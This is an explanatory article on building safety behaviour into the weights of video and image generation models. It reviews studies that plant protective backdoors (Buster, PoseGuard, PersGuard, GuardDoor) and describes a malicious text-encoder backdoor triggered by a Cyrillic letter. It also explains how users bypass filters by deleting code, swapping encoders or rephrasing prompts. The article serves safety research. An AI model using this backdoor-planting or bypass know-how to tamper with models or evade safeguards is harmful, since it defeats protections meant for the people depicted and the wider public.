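# Building safety behaviour into the weights of video generation models

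## How video generators are directed, and where a safeguard can sit

A video generation model is a system of neural networks that produces short videos from instructions, which may be a sentence, a photograph, a sequence of body positions or a mixture of these. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many small steps until a coherent clip remains. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, as ByteDance does with Seedance. Others publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's output. Wan, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

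These systems can also produce pornography, gore and false footage of real people. The usual protection is a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. A filter works well enough on a company's own server, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without one. Some researchers therefore try to build the protection into the model's weights, so that every downloaded copy includes it. Such an in-weight safeguard may make the model return a black frame for certain inputs or leave it unable to generate certain content. This work is at an early stage, and much of the evidence on how long in-weight safeguards last comes from image generators. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes safeguards for video generators as far less developed than those for language models.

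### From noise to video

Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 832 by 480 pixels contains about 144 million colour values. Running a large network over all of them dozens of times would take too much computation, so most models work on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, according to the overview of the field in *Pave-GRPO* (2026). An encoder network shrinks the video in height, width and length, and a decoder network turns a latent back into pixels.

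Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, set out the standard training procedure. The encoder first turns a real video into a clean latent $x_0$. The training program picks a step $t$ at random and mixes noise into the latent:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same shape as the latent, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number between 1 and 0 from a fixed schedule. It falls as $t$ grows, so that $x_t$ is nearly clean at small $t$ and nearly pure noise at large $t$. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, whose parameters are $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the step number and a condition $c$ such as a text prompt. Its task is to predict the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

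$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The double bars with the exponent give the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training videos, noise samples and steps. A developer who wants different behaviour under a particular condition can keep this procedure and change only the target for that condition. Newer models such as Wan use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the difference between the clean latent and the noise) instead of the noise (*Diffusion Knows Transparency*, 2025).

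To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network for a prediction, removes part of the noise and repeats. According to Kundu and colleagues, the early steps settle the scene and the coarse motion, while the late ones mostly refine local appearance. Many programs also run the network twice at each step, once with the condition and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference:

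$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

In classifier-free guidance, $\varnothing$ is the empty condition, and a larger guidance scale $w$ makes the result follow the prompt more closely.

The design of the denoising network has changed. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the common approach at the time, which was to take a trained image generator, usually Stable Diffusion, freeze the layers that draw single frames, and train new temporal layers to link the frames. Later models such as Wan and CogVideoX use a transformer that processes patches of space and time together. Findings about image generators probably apply more directly to the older design, because it contains an image generator.

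### Text, images and skeletons as conditions

In the loss, $c$ stands for every input that directs generation, and these inputs enter the network in different ways. A text encoder turns a prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention lets each part of the latent draw on the vectors that match it best. The program usually adds a reference image more directly, by encoding it and joining it to the noisy latent as extra channels or an extra frame. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) describes using both methods together as the usual arrangement for models that animate a picture according to a prompt.

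When a generator takes both a picture and a text prompt, harm can come from the combination. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of two rival presidential candidates and the instruction to make them hug. Neither is objectionable alone, but together they produce false footage. Across the 392 picture-prompt pairs in the test set, filters that checked only the text or only the picture failed about 80% of the time in seven of ten categories of harm, though the generators tested were already old.

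Pose-driven animation adds a third kind of condition. A pose skeleton is a stick figure that marks the position of a person's joints in one frame. The user supplies a photograph of one person and a sequence of skeletons, which a pose estimator such as DWPose typically extracts from a video of somebody else. The generator then produces a video of the photographed person making those movements.

*Animate Anyone* (2023) established the design that many later systems extended. A network called ReferenceNet extracts features of the person's appearance from the photograph. It runs once, while the denoising network processes every frame many times. A much smaller network, the Pose Guider, uses four convolution layers to bring each skeleton image to the latent's resolution, and the program adds the result to the noisy latent before denoising begins. Temporal layers keep the motion continuous between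 frames.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dormant* that a single available photograph is enough to place someone in a violent or illegal scene. A text filter does little to prevent this, since the unsafe part of the request may lie entirely in the pose skeletons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *PoseGuard* by training a generator to degrade its output when it receives an unsafe pose.

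### How readily generators produce unsafe video

The first systematic evidence is from 2024, when Pang and colleagues collected unsafe prompts from the message board 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica and ran them through MagicTime, an open model. After removing duplicates and poor clips, they had 2,112 candidate videos. They recruited 600 people online to judge 30 videos each and discarded 197 participants who failed an attention check. Using the labels from the remaining 403, they identified 937 videos as unsafe, or 44% of the candidates. This figure does not measure the rate of unsafe output in ordinary use, because every prompt came from a collection of unsafe ones. The categories are also broad. The largest, "Distorted/Weird", holds 590 videos, and some of those may be unpleasant mainly because of the model's poor image quality at the time.

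*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested nine video generators on 689 prompts covering 14 kinds of risk, with both GPT-4 and human volunteers as judges. No model was safest in every category. Runway's Gen3, for example, produced no pornography but complied with every request in the public figures category. Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest average rate of unsafe output, 18.9% by human judgement, which Miao and colleagues attributed largely to the model often failing to draw what was requested. They worried that better generators would therefore be less safe, and later measurements fit that concern.

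In *Multi2AV-Safety*, published in August 2026, Jiang, Miao and colleagues tested four recent models that generate video with sound. They built 11,024 harmful requests from combinations of text, images, audio and video, and three experts labelled all 32,592 outputs. Among the open models, LTX-2 produced the targeted harm for 91.7% of its requests, daVinci-MagiHuman for 78.8% and MiniMax-H3 for 73.2%. Seedance 2.0, a closed service with commercial safeguards, did so for 34.0%. These requests were again written to cause harm, and the comparison does not show how much of Seedance's lower rate comes from its weights and how much from its filters. Plain requests succeeded more often than disguised ones on all three open models, while disguised ones succeeded more often on Seedance. That is roughly what one would expect if the open models had few safeguards for a disguise to evade.

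Kundu and colleagues found similar results in a broader set of somewhat older models. Across nine open-weight generators without added defences, a safety classifier rated on average 51% of clips safe on one set of prompts and 25% on another. The three generators that start from an image did worst on the second set, with 3% to 8% of clips rated safe.

### Before the model, in its weights, or after it

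A developer can place a safeguard before the model, after it, or in its weights. A classifier placed before the model examines the prompt or reference image and refuses unsafe requests. One placed after the model examines the finished frames and withholds unsafe ones, so each rejected video wastes a full generation run. Hosted services often use both. *Sora 2*, OpenAI's safety document for its video model, lists classifiers for input prompts, output frames and audio transcripts. Pang and colleagues call defences that alter the weights "model-write".

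Some safeguards run during generation but are not part of the weights. One is a detector that inspects half-finished latents. Another is *InGuard* (2026), which grades each prompt, adjusts the encoded form of risky ones and checks an intermediate latent. It reached safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8% on five open-weight image generators, but it does not change the generator's parameters, so the original model still works without it.

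The same weakness affects every filter around an open-weight model. A release consists of the weights and a program that loads them, encodes the prompt, runs the denoising loop and decodes the result. The filter is one more call in that program. A user can delete the call or load the weights into a program without it, and the videos will be the same because the denoising network does not depend on the filter. In a hosted service, the company runs the program on its server, where users have no access to it.

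A user cannot remove an in-weight safeguard by deleting a line of code, because the weights that generate the video also suppress unsafe content. Removing it requires retraining or editing those weights. The safeguard's value depends on how much skill, data and computing power that takes.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers add an in-weight safeguard by training an existing model further. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, which gives developers the most freedom but uses the most memory and carries the greatest risk that the model loses abilities it learned in pretraining.

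Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper alternative. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 1024 by 1024, it holds 1,048,576 parameters, and full fine-tuning would train all of them. With a rank of 4, $B$ is 1024 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1024, so the adapter has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 parameters, or one for every 128 in the full matrix, but the correction can only act along four directions. *AlignGuard* uses adapters of this type as "safety experts" for image generators.

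A developer can publish an adapter as a separate small file, but it then has the same weakness as a filter, since a user can decline to load it. If the developer instead adds $BA$ to $W$ and publishes only the sum, nothing in the file marks which part was the safeguard. Adapters make training less demanding for everyone, including users who train their own to bring the suppressed content back.

### Measures of quality and safety

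Researchers need to know whether a safeguard suppresses what it should and whether it spoils anything else. Three common measures concern the second question.

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. A pretrained video network turns each clip into a vector of features, and the evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each collection, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

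$$\mathrm{FVD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FVD is better. FVD measures collections of videos rather than single clips, so damage to one narrow kind of harmless video may barely change the score.

SSIM and LPIPS each compare a frame with a reference frame. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart two images are in the internal features of an image network, so a lower score means the images are more alike. In pose-driven animation, the reference is usually the real video from which the skeletons were extracted. In other work, it is the unmodified model's output for the same prompt and starting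 noise. For example, *SP-Guard* (2025), which studies image generators, takes low LPIPS as a sign that its safety method left pictures close to the originals.

Many studies measure safety by running a nudity detector over the output and reporting the share of frames it flags. That share depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Because it judges each frame separately, the detector can miss what Miao and colleagues showed, that harmless frames can form an unsafe sequence, as when a billboard displays an obscenity in two halves. Ruined video also passes the detector, so a safety score means little without a quality score from the same run. When Kundu and colleagues intervened too late in the network, their safety rate rose to 1.0, the maximum, because the model had stopped producing usable video.

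The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs that yield the content a safeguard should block. Jiang and colleagues also apply it to plain harmful requests, and count a refusal as a failed attack. The rate depends heavily on who judges success. Jiang and colleagues' three automated judges agreed unanimously on only 62% of outputs, compared with 96% for the human experts, whose labels they reported. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 200 image generators, found that rates based only on a detector consistently overstate the danger, because the detector also flags images that no longer match the request or have degraded into artefacts.

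## How a backdoor becomes a safeguard

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, which makes it give an output chosen in advance. Security researchers mostly know backdoors as an attack. For example, an attacker might add photographs with a small coloured patch to an image classifier's training data, all under the same wrong label, so that the classifier learns to assign that label to any image with the patch. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists backdoors among the main safety risks for diffusion models. But a defender can use the same training to make a model produce harmless pictures from unsafe inputs.

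### Two goals in one training run

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, study beneficial backdoors in language models and write a backdoored model as a function with two branches:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}s(x)&\text{if }x\text{ contains the trigger}\\ f(x)&\text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the backdoored model, $f$ is the original one, and $s(x)$ is the chosen output for the input $x$. The weights contain no such if-statement. Training has to make a single set of parameters $\theta$ approximate both branches, which it does with a loss of two terms:

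$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_{\text{trigger}}}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y')\right]$$

The clean set pairs ordinary inputs with ordinary outputs, and the trigger set pairs inputs that contain the trigger with the chosen output. The function $\ell$ measures the error on one example, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor relative to normal behaviour.

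The two terms do not conflict as long as the network can distinguish the two sets, because each input then has only one correct answer. The model can usually already produce the chosen output, so training only has to redirect some inputs to it.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, carried this out on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained only its text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that match pictures with captions. In one of their attacks, replacing the Latin "o" in a prompt about boats on a lake with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter produced a picture of the singer Rick Astley. They kept a frozen copy of the original encoder $E$ as a teacher and trained a second copy $\tilde{E}$ with this loss:

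$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(E(w),\tilde{E}(w)\big)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}d\big(E(y_t),\tilde{E}(v\oplus t)\big)$$

For an ordinary prompt $w$, the new encoder should return the same vectors as the old one. For a prompt $v$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, it should return what the old encoder returns for the target prompt $y_t$. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, so it reaches its minimum of −1 when two embeddings point the same way.

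Struppek and colleagues varied the weight $\beta$ and also tried removing the utility term, the part of the loss that preserves normal behaviour. In the table, FID is the still-image counterpart of FVD. Accuracy is the share of photographs that the text encoder labels correctly when paired with CLIP's unmodified image encoder.

| Training | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original | FID (lower is better) | Labelling accuracy |
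|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| $\beta=0$ (no backdoor) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.0% |
| $\beta=10$ | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.8% |
| Backdoor term alone | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

At $\beta=0.1$ the encoder learned the backdoor and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy. The run without a backdoor lost slightly more, so the drop probably comes from the extra training rather than the backdoor. With the backdoor term alone, the encoder also mapped ordinary prompts towards the target and became useless.

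### Unsafe inputs as triggers

An inverted backdoor uses the same loss as a malicious one but different training data. The defender fills the trigger set with unsafe inputs and pairs them with a safe target, such as a black frame or a harmless picture.

Turning a backdoor into a safeguard changes who supplies the trigger. An attacker wants the backdoor to fire and can choose a trigger the network easily recognises, so one odd character is enough. A safeguard has to fire on prompts from users who would rather avoid triggering it, and if it reacts only to the word "naked", they can write "undressed" instead.

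A backdoor's trigger can be fixed, such as one particular character, word or pose, or it can be semantic, which means it is a meaning, however the user expresses it. A semantic trigger covers every wording of a text request, and for pose skeletons it would cover the same act by bodies of different sizes, seen from different angles. A fixed trigger misses such variations and also blocks harmless requests. For example, a trigger on the word "nudity" blocks a request for a sign that forbids nudity. A safeguard therefore needs semantic triggers, but these are harder to train, because the network must learn the boundaries of a category of content instead of recognising a single token.

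### Removing words and names

Struppek and colleagues presented their work mainly as a warning about tampered encoders, but they also used it to suppress nudity. They used words associated with nudity as triggers and replaced them with an empty string, so that the encoder would treat a prompt as if those words were missing. Training needed only the captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection of captioned pictures, and not the pictures themselves. Planting a single backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor.

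The evidence for the nudity version is thin. Struppek and colleagues showed sample pictures with the nudity removed, but measured no removal rate. They also noted that a phrase such as "taking a shower" could still lead to a nude picture, because it contains none of the trigger words. The effect on ordinary prompts is better documented. Labelling accuracy stayed about the same even when one encoder held 32 backdoors that, like the nudity version, replace a single word or attribute.

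The same group then tried to remove particular people's names from CLIP. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) mapped celebrities' names to the word "human". Before this training, CLIP chose the right name from a list for photographs of everyone the researchers selected. Afterwards it did so for none of them, even with 64 names removed at once, and its labelling accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A filter could also block names, but Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that a downloadable filter would have to include the list of people who asked for protection.

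Faces were harder to remove than names. When Hintersdorf and colleagues used faces as triggers in the image encoder, they could remove one or two people completely, but as they added more, the model began to recognise some of them again. Removing 64 people lowered labelling accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, even with a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. They suggest that faces are harder because they change with angle, light and age, while a name is always spelled the same way, and because the embeddings of different faces lie closer together than those of names, which makes it harder to move one without affecting others. Both problems probably apply to unsafe poses and scenes as well.

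A name, like any other fixed trigger, can be bypassed with a related term. Hintersdorf and colleagues expected that an encoder trained to forget "Arnold Schwarzenegger" would still respond to "Terminator", and proposed remapping a whole region around the name in the embedding space.

### Buster and the meaning of a prompt

*Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, December 2024) uses a prompt's meaning as the trigger. It keeps Struppek and colleagues' two-part loss and again trains only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its triggers are whole harmful prompts, all of which it maps to "A photo of a cute cat".

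They drew these prompts from two collections, 500 from 4chan and 4,710 from I2P, a benchmark of real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They used 80% for training and kept the rest for testing. Because so few examples cannot cover every way of asking, they generated more by Langevin dynamics, a method that combines gradient steps with random noise:

$$y^{(n+1)}=y^{(n)}-\eta\,\nabla J(y^{(n)})+\epsilon^{(n)}$$

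Here, each position in the "soft" prompt $y$ has a score for every word in the vocabulary instead of a single word. $J$ falls as the prompt's embedding gets closer to those of known harmful prompts, $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is the noise. The resulting prompts need not be readable, since they are used only as training data.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the encoder to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording, using pairs written with ChatGPT. One pair matched a naked man running in a park with a notice that forbids running there without clothes. The harmless prompts were added to the clean set, alongside ordinary LAION captions. The researchers report that 400 training steps took 45 seconds on one A100 processor, but elsewhere they say fine-tuning took five minutes.

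Zhao and colleagues measured success as the share of the unmodified model's unsafe pictures that no longer appeared. On the sexual prompts from I2P, Buster removed 92.1% according to a nudity detector and 95.4% according to a broader classifier of inappropriate images. ESD, a concept-erasure method, came closest on the nudity detector with 88.6%. The 100% they report on 4chan prompts deserves less weight, because every method's nudity-removal rate on those prompts is a multiple of one seventh, so the unmodified model probably produced only about seven flagged pictures.

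Buster also worked on prompts from a collection it had not trained on, though less well. Removal rates there ranged from 78.8% for illegal activity to 97.0% for harassment, and the rate for sexual content was 87.9%. Each category had only 33 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by about three percentage points.

On ordinary prompts, the pictures changed little. FID rose from 17.04 to 17.86, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 24.65 to 24.13. The encoder's labelling accuracy fell more, from 69.8% to between 59.8% and 65.9%, depending on the category of harm it had been trained to redirect. Struppek and colleagues' single-character trigger had lowered accuracy on the same benchmark by about half a point, so the broader trigger seems to disturb more of what the encoder had previously learned.

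The decline was greater for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On 4chan prompts that Zhao and colleagues had rewritten to remove the offensive content, the CLIP score fell from 19.54 with the original encoder to 18.02 with Buster. Buster still handled some of these harmless prompts well, including requests for a poster against nudity in a gym and a picture of two dogs "wearing no clothes".

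The redirection was also incomplete. A prompt about three naked people running produced three cats running along a road, and one about undressed strangers in a library produced a cat in a library. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of deep understanding. These results also show that parts of the original request still reach the image generator, which is a problem if one of those parts is unsafe.

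### Other places to plant a trigger

Buster's safeguard sits entirely in the text encoder. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a developer can attach the same encoder to a different image generator without retraining. But a user can just as easily replace the encoder. The original CLIP encoder is public, and Stable Diffusion with that encoder is the undefended baseline that Zhao and colleagues used. They assumed an attacker who can switch off filters but cannot retrain the model, and swapping the encoder requires no training. A safeguard in the text encoder also doesn't screen reference images or pose skeletons.

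A later paper, *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025), puts the trigger in the photograph to be protected and trains the image encoder of an editing model to respond to it. The owner of a photograph sends it to the model's developer, who encodes it as a latent and decodes it again. The reconstruction carries invisible noise that depends on the content of the photograph, and this noise is the trigger. When someone later tries to edit the marked photograph, the encoder represents it as a black image. One term of the training loss keeps unmarked pictures intact, and the other pulls the encoding of marked ones towards black. Because the protected person supplies the trigger, users can't avoid it by rephrasing their requests, but an unmarked copy of the photograph has no protection.

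*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trained both the text encoder and the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to stop users from generating new pictures of a person by fine-tuning a published model on that person's photographs. It compared three safe targets: a warning sign stamped on the picture, a scene with the person missing, and a substitute such as Superman. On a scale where 1 means identical image features, the similarity between the results and the protected subject fell from 0.84 to about 0.30 when the subject was missing or replaced, but only to 0.54 with the warning sign, which leaves the subject in view. A third loss term helps the backdoor survive the user's fine-tuning.

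The trigger in *PersGuard* depends partly on the words users choose when they fine-tune. Protection weakened considerably when those words differed from the ones in the defender's training data. Liu and colleagues recovered much of the protection by training on several sentence patterns and placeholder names. Varying the sentence patterns helped more than varying the names.

All these experiments used still-image models. The main video example is *PoseGuard*, in which Wang and colleagues use unsafe poses as triggers. Tools for finding malicious backdoors might also find protective ones. *Responsible Diffusion* describes one such tool, T2IShield, which detects triggers in text-to-image models from unusual cross-attention patterns and then locates them in the prompt.

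### A substitute picture instead of a refusal

A language model's refusal is also a trained response to a type of input, and it fits the same two-branch formula. Li and colleagues built a version that refuses harmful requests when a special marker appears in the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the user's message). Without the marker, the model behaves as before. This can work for a company that runs the model on its own server, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the marker out. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to respond to the unsafe request itself.

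Unlike a language model, a diffusion model also can't return a refusal with a reason, because it only outputs pictures or video. Someone who asks Buster for a nude and receives a cat may conclude that the model misunderstood. Someone whose harmless prompt resembled a harmful one may conclude the same, with no way of knowing that a safeguard intervened or that a different wording might work.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer could adjust the encoder's output so that the system shows a rejection message, but they prefer a substitute picture because it still appears when a user runs the model locally with the safety checks switched off. They also tested a different object for each category of harm, so that only someone who knows the code can tell which category the encoder detected. The warning sign in *PersGuard*, a red exclamation mark, is easier to understand. A black frame is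 more ambiguous, since a user could mistake it for a software fault.

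## Linking unsafe poses to blank or blurred frames

PoseGuard, published by Wang and colleagues in August 2025, uses a backdoor as a safeguard in pose-driven animation. They trained a generator to return black or blurred frames when a skeleton shows one of a set of unsafe poses, and to work as well as before with any other skeleton. They describe it as the first method to build such a safeguard into a pose-driven generator.

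Wang and colleagues assume a user who has the code that runs the generator and can remove any filter from it. They call PoseGuard tamper-resistant because it is part of the denoising network, but they did not test it against users who retrain that network. The unprotected weights of the generator they used are also public, so PoseGuard could have protected that generator only if its developers had applied it before release.

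### Unsafe poses and fashion videos

The training data includes up to 32 of the 50 unsafe poses that Wang and colleagues collected. They divide the collection into three classes. Discriminatory poses include kneeling and offensive salutes, sexual poses are likely to lead to pornographic video, and copyright-sensitive poses imitate images associated with a particular celebrity. Wang and colleagues describe the collection as balanced, but in their overview they label 28 poses as sexual, 12 as copyright-sensitive and 10 as discriminatory.

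Wang and colleagues found 26 of the sexual poses on the website Render-State and the other two on Civitai, where people share image models and pictures. All the copyright-sensitive poses came from Google searches, and the discriminatory ones came from these sources and Wikipedia. They mention filtering by a language model and annotation by experts, but they do not say who the experts were or how often they agreed. They then used DWPose to extract a skeleton from each picture.

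Each training example pairs one skeleton with one picture. This suits a salute, which is offensive in a single frame, but not a celebrity's dance step that people recognise only from its motion. Wang and colleagues show sample videos in which unsafe poses occur in the middle of otherwise harmless sequences. They report that PoseGuard handles these transitions but give no numbers.

The harmless poses come from UBC-Fashion, a dataset that *DwNet* (Zablotskaia, Siarohin and Zhao, 2019) introduced to test pose-driven animation. It has 500 training videos and 100 test videos, each about 350 frames long and showing one person in front of a fixed camera. The clothes vary widely, but the movements do not need to, because the videos are meant to show the clothes.

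The generator is *Moore AnimateAnyone*, a reproduction of Animate Anyone by Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics processors. Moore Threads describes it as a very preliminary version with roughly 80% of the original's performance. The company also warns that artefacts may appear in the background when the photograph has a clean one, and that the video may flicker when the scene is static or the motion slight. Clean backgrounds and little motion are both common in the fashion videos.

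The undefended generator had a weak starting FVD of 284 on the fashion videos, while *Animate Anyone* reports 81.6 for the original system. Part of this gap probably comes from training data, since the original system was trained on the fashion videos for that comparison and the reproduction apparently was not.

### The two training losses

Wang and colleagues trained the denoising network in two ways. Full fine-tuning uses this loss:

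$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(p))\rVert_2^2\right]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(i)},t,\tau(p_i))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is the usual noise-prediction loss. Its noisy latent $x_t$ comes from a real frame of a fashion video, $p$ is the skeleton of the person in that frame, and $\tau$ is the pose encoder. The second term has the same form, but $p_i$ is one of the $N$ unsafe skeletons and $x_t^{(i)}$ is a noisy latent of that skeleton's safe target, a black frame by default.

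The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safety term. Wang and colleagues do not report the value they used. Their formula, as written, sums the losses for the unsafe poses instead of averaging them, so the safety term gains weight as the number of poses grows unless the developer lowers $\lambda$.

The second method freezes the original weights and trains LoRA adapters with the safety term alone:

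$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoRA}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(i)},t,\tau(p_i))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ includes the adapters, which are the only part that changes during training. This training uses no fashion videos. Wang and colleagues expected the frozen weights to preserve the quality of harmless videos without them.

Neither method changes the pose encoder or ReferenceNet, the network that encodes the person's appearance. Wang and colleagues also fully fine-tuned ReferenceNet together with the denoising network, using four unsafe poses. On harmless videos, FVD worsened from 282 to 339, but LPIPS improved slightly, from 0.094 to 0.086. They concluded that the extra training was not worthwhile.

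### A training step for each kind of pose

For a harmless example, the program takes two frames from the same fashion video, one as the picture to reconstruct and the other as the reference photograph. Training then works as it does for any diffusion model, with the skeleton and the photograph as conditions.

For an unsafe example, the program supplies an unsafe skeleton but encodes a black frame instead of a picture of someone in that pose. The remaining steps are the same. The network never receives an explicit label marking the skeleton as unsafe.

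A simplified example with a single latent value shows how this changes the output. Suppose the value is 1 in a picture of the person and −1 in a black frame. At a step with $\bar{\alpha}_t=0.04$, the program multiplies the clean value by 0.2 and the noise by about 0.98. If the noise is 0.5, the noisy value for the black frame is

$$0.2\times(-1)+0.98\times0.5=0.29$$

The correct prediction is 0.5. A network that still draws the person would predict $(0.29-0.2)/0.98\approx0.09$, which fits a clean value of 1, and its squared error would be about 0.17. Training reduces this error until the network's predictions for this skeleton fit a black frame.

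When a user generates a video, the latent starts as pure noise, so the first predictions depend on the skeleton and the photograph. If the skeleton is unsafe, the predictions fit a black frame, and each denoising step moves the latent closer to black.

### Results with black frames

Wang and colleagues measured harmless videos with the usual quality scores. To measure suppression, they gave the same unsafe pose to the defended and undefended generators and compared the two outputs. An SSIM of 1 means the defence changed nothing, and a value near 0 means the outputs have little in common.

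| Training | Unsafe poses in training | Harmless videos: FVD (lower is better) | Harmless videos: SSIM (higher is better) | Harmless videos: LPIPS (lower is better) | Unsafe poses: SSIM with undefended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 284 | 0.885 | 0.084 | 1.000 |
| Full | 1 | 263 | 0.872 | 0.094 | 0.085 |
| Full | 4 | 282 | 0.880 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| Full | 8 | 255 | 0.883 | 0.080 | 0.101 |
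| Full | 16 | 282 | 0.860 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Full | 32 | 338 | 0.865 | 0.112 | 0.248 |
| LoRA | 1 | 571 | 0.840 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| LoRA | 4 | 403 | 0.848 | 0.186 | 0.349 |
| LoRA | 8 | 631 | 0.784 | 0.260 | 0.388 |
| LoRA | 16 | 702 | 0.759 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| LoRA | 32 | 1,161 | 0.512 | 0.431 | 0.279 |

Full fine-tuning seems to reduce video quality only slightly. With up to 16 poses, FVD was no higher than the undefended generator's. With 32 poses, it rose to 338, and SSIM was 0.865 instead of 0.885. Suppression also weakened with more poses, but the defended output remained very different from the original.

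However, the comparison probably makes full fine-tuning look better than it is. The fully fine-tuned generator was trained and tested on fashion videos, while the undefended version did not get this extra training. The training may have improved the scores enough to hide some damage from the safety term. Struppek and colleagues could separate the two effects in their text encoder because they also trained one without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues report no equivalent run.

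The LoRA version did much worse. Its FVD was twice that of the undefended generator with one unsafe pose and four times as high with 32. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that its quality remains within practical limits, but they do not state those limits. An SSIM of 0.512 and an FVD of 1,161 are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

FVD matters here because SSIM scores frames one at a time and can miss faults in motion. *RAIN* (2024), a paper on real-time animation, reports an example on the same fashion videos. After a change stopped frames from drawing on later ones, the output had an obvious jitter every four frames. FVD rose from 85 to 285, but SSIM only fell from 0.921 to 0.918. A small drop in SSIM in the LoRA version could therefore accompany a serious loss of smoothness.

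Small differences in the table are weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues give a single result for each setting and a reader cannot tell how much of the variation is chance. For example, LoRA's FVD was lower with four poses than with one, and full fine-tuning scored better with eight poses than with one.

They also report PSNR, a measure based on the squared difference between pixels, but those figures are probably wrong. According to *RAIN*, PSNR values above 30 on the fashion videos result from evaluation code that stores pixels as 8-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 255. For example, a difference of 16 squares to 256, which is stored as 0. The faulty calculation raises *RAIN*'s own PSNR from 23.99 to 37.20. *High Quality Human Image Animation using Regional Supervision and Motion Blur Condition* (2024) also reports a PSNR error in the evaluation code of DisCo, an earlier animation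 system.

Wang and colleagues cite DisCo as one source of their measures, but they do not name the code they used. Their undefended generator's PSNR of 35.8 fits the pattern, as does the unusually high PSNR of 32.7 for the outputs with the lowest SSIM in a later experiment. SSIM, LPIPS and FVD are safer measures of PoseGuard's performance.

### Why a frozen model still changes

Freezing the original weights does not preserve the original output. If $h$ is the input to a layer with an adapter, the layer computes

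$$W'h=Wh+BAh$$

The frozen matrix $W$ still contributes $Wh$, but the adapter adds $BAh$ for every input, harmless or unsafe. The output stays the same only if $BAh$ is zero. With rank 4, that happens when $h$ is orthogonal to all four rows of $A$, or when $B$ maps $Ah$ to zero.

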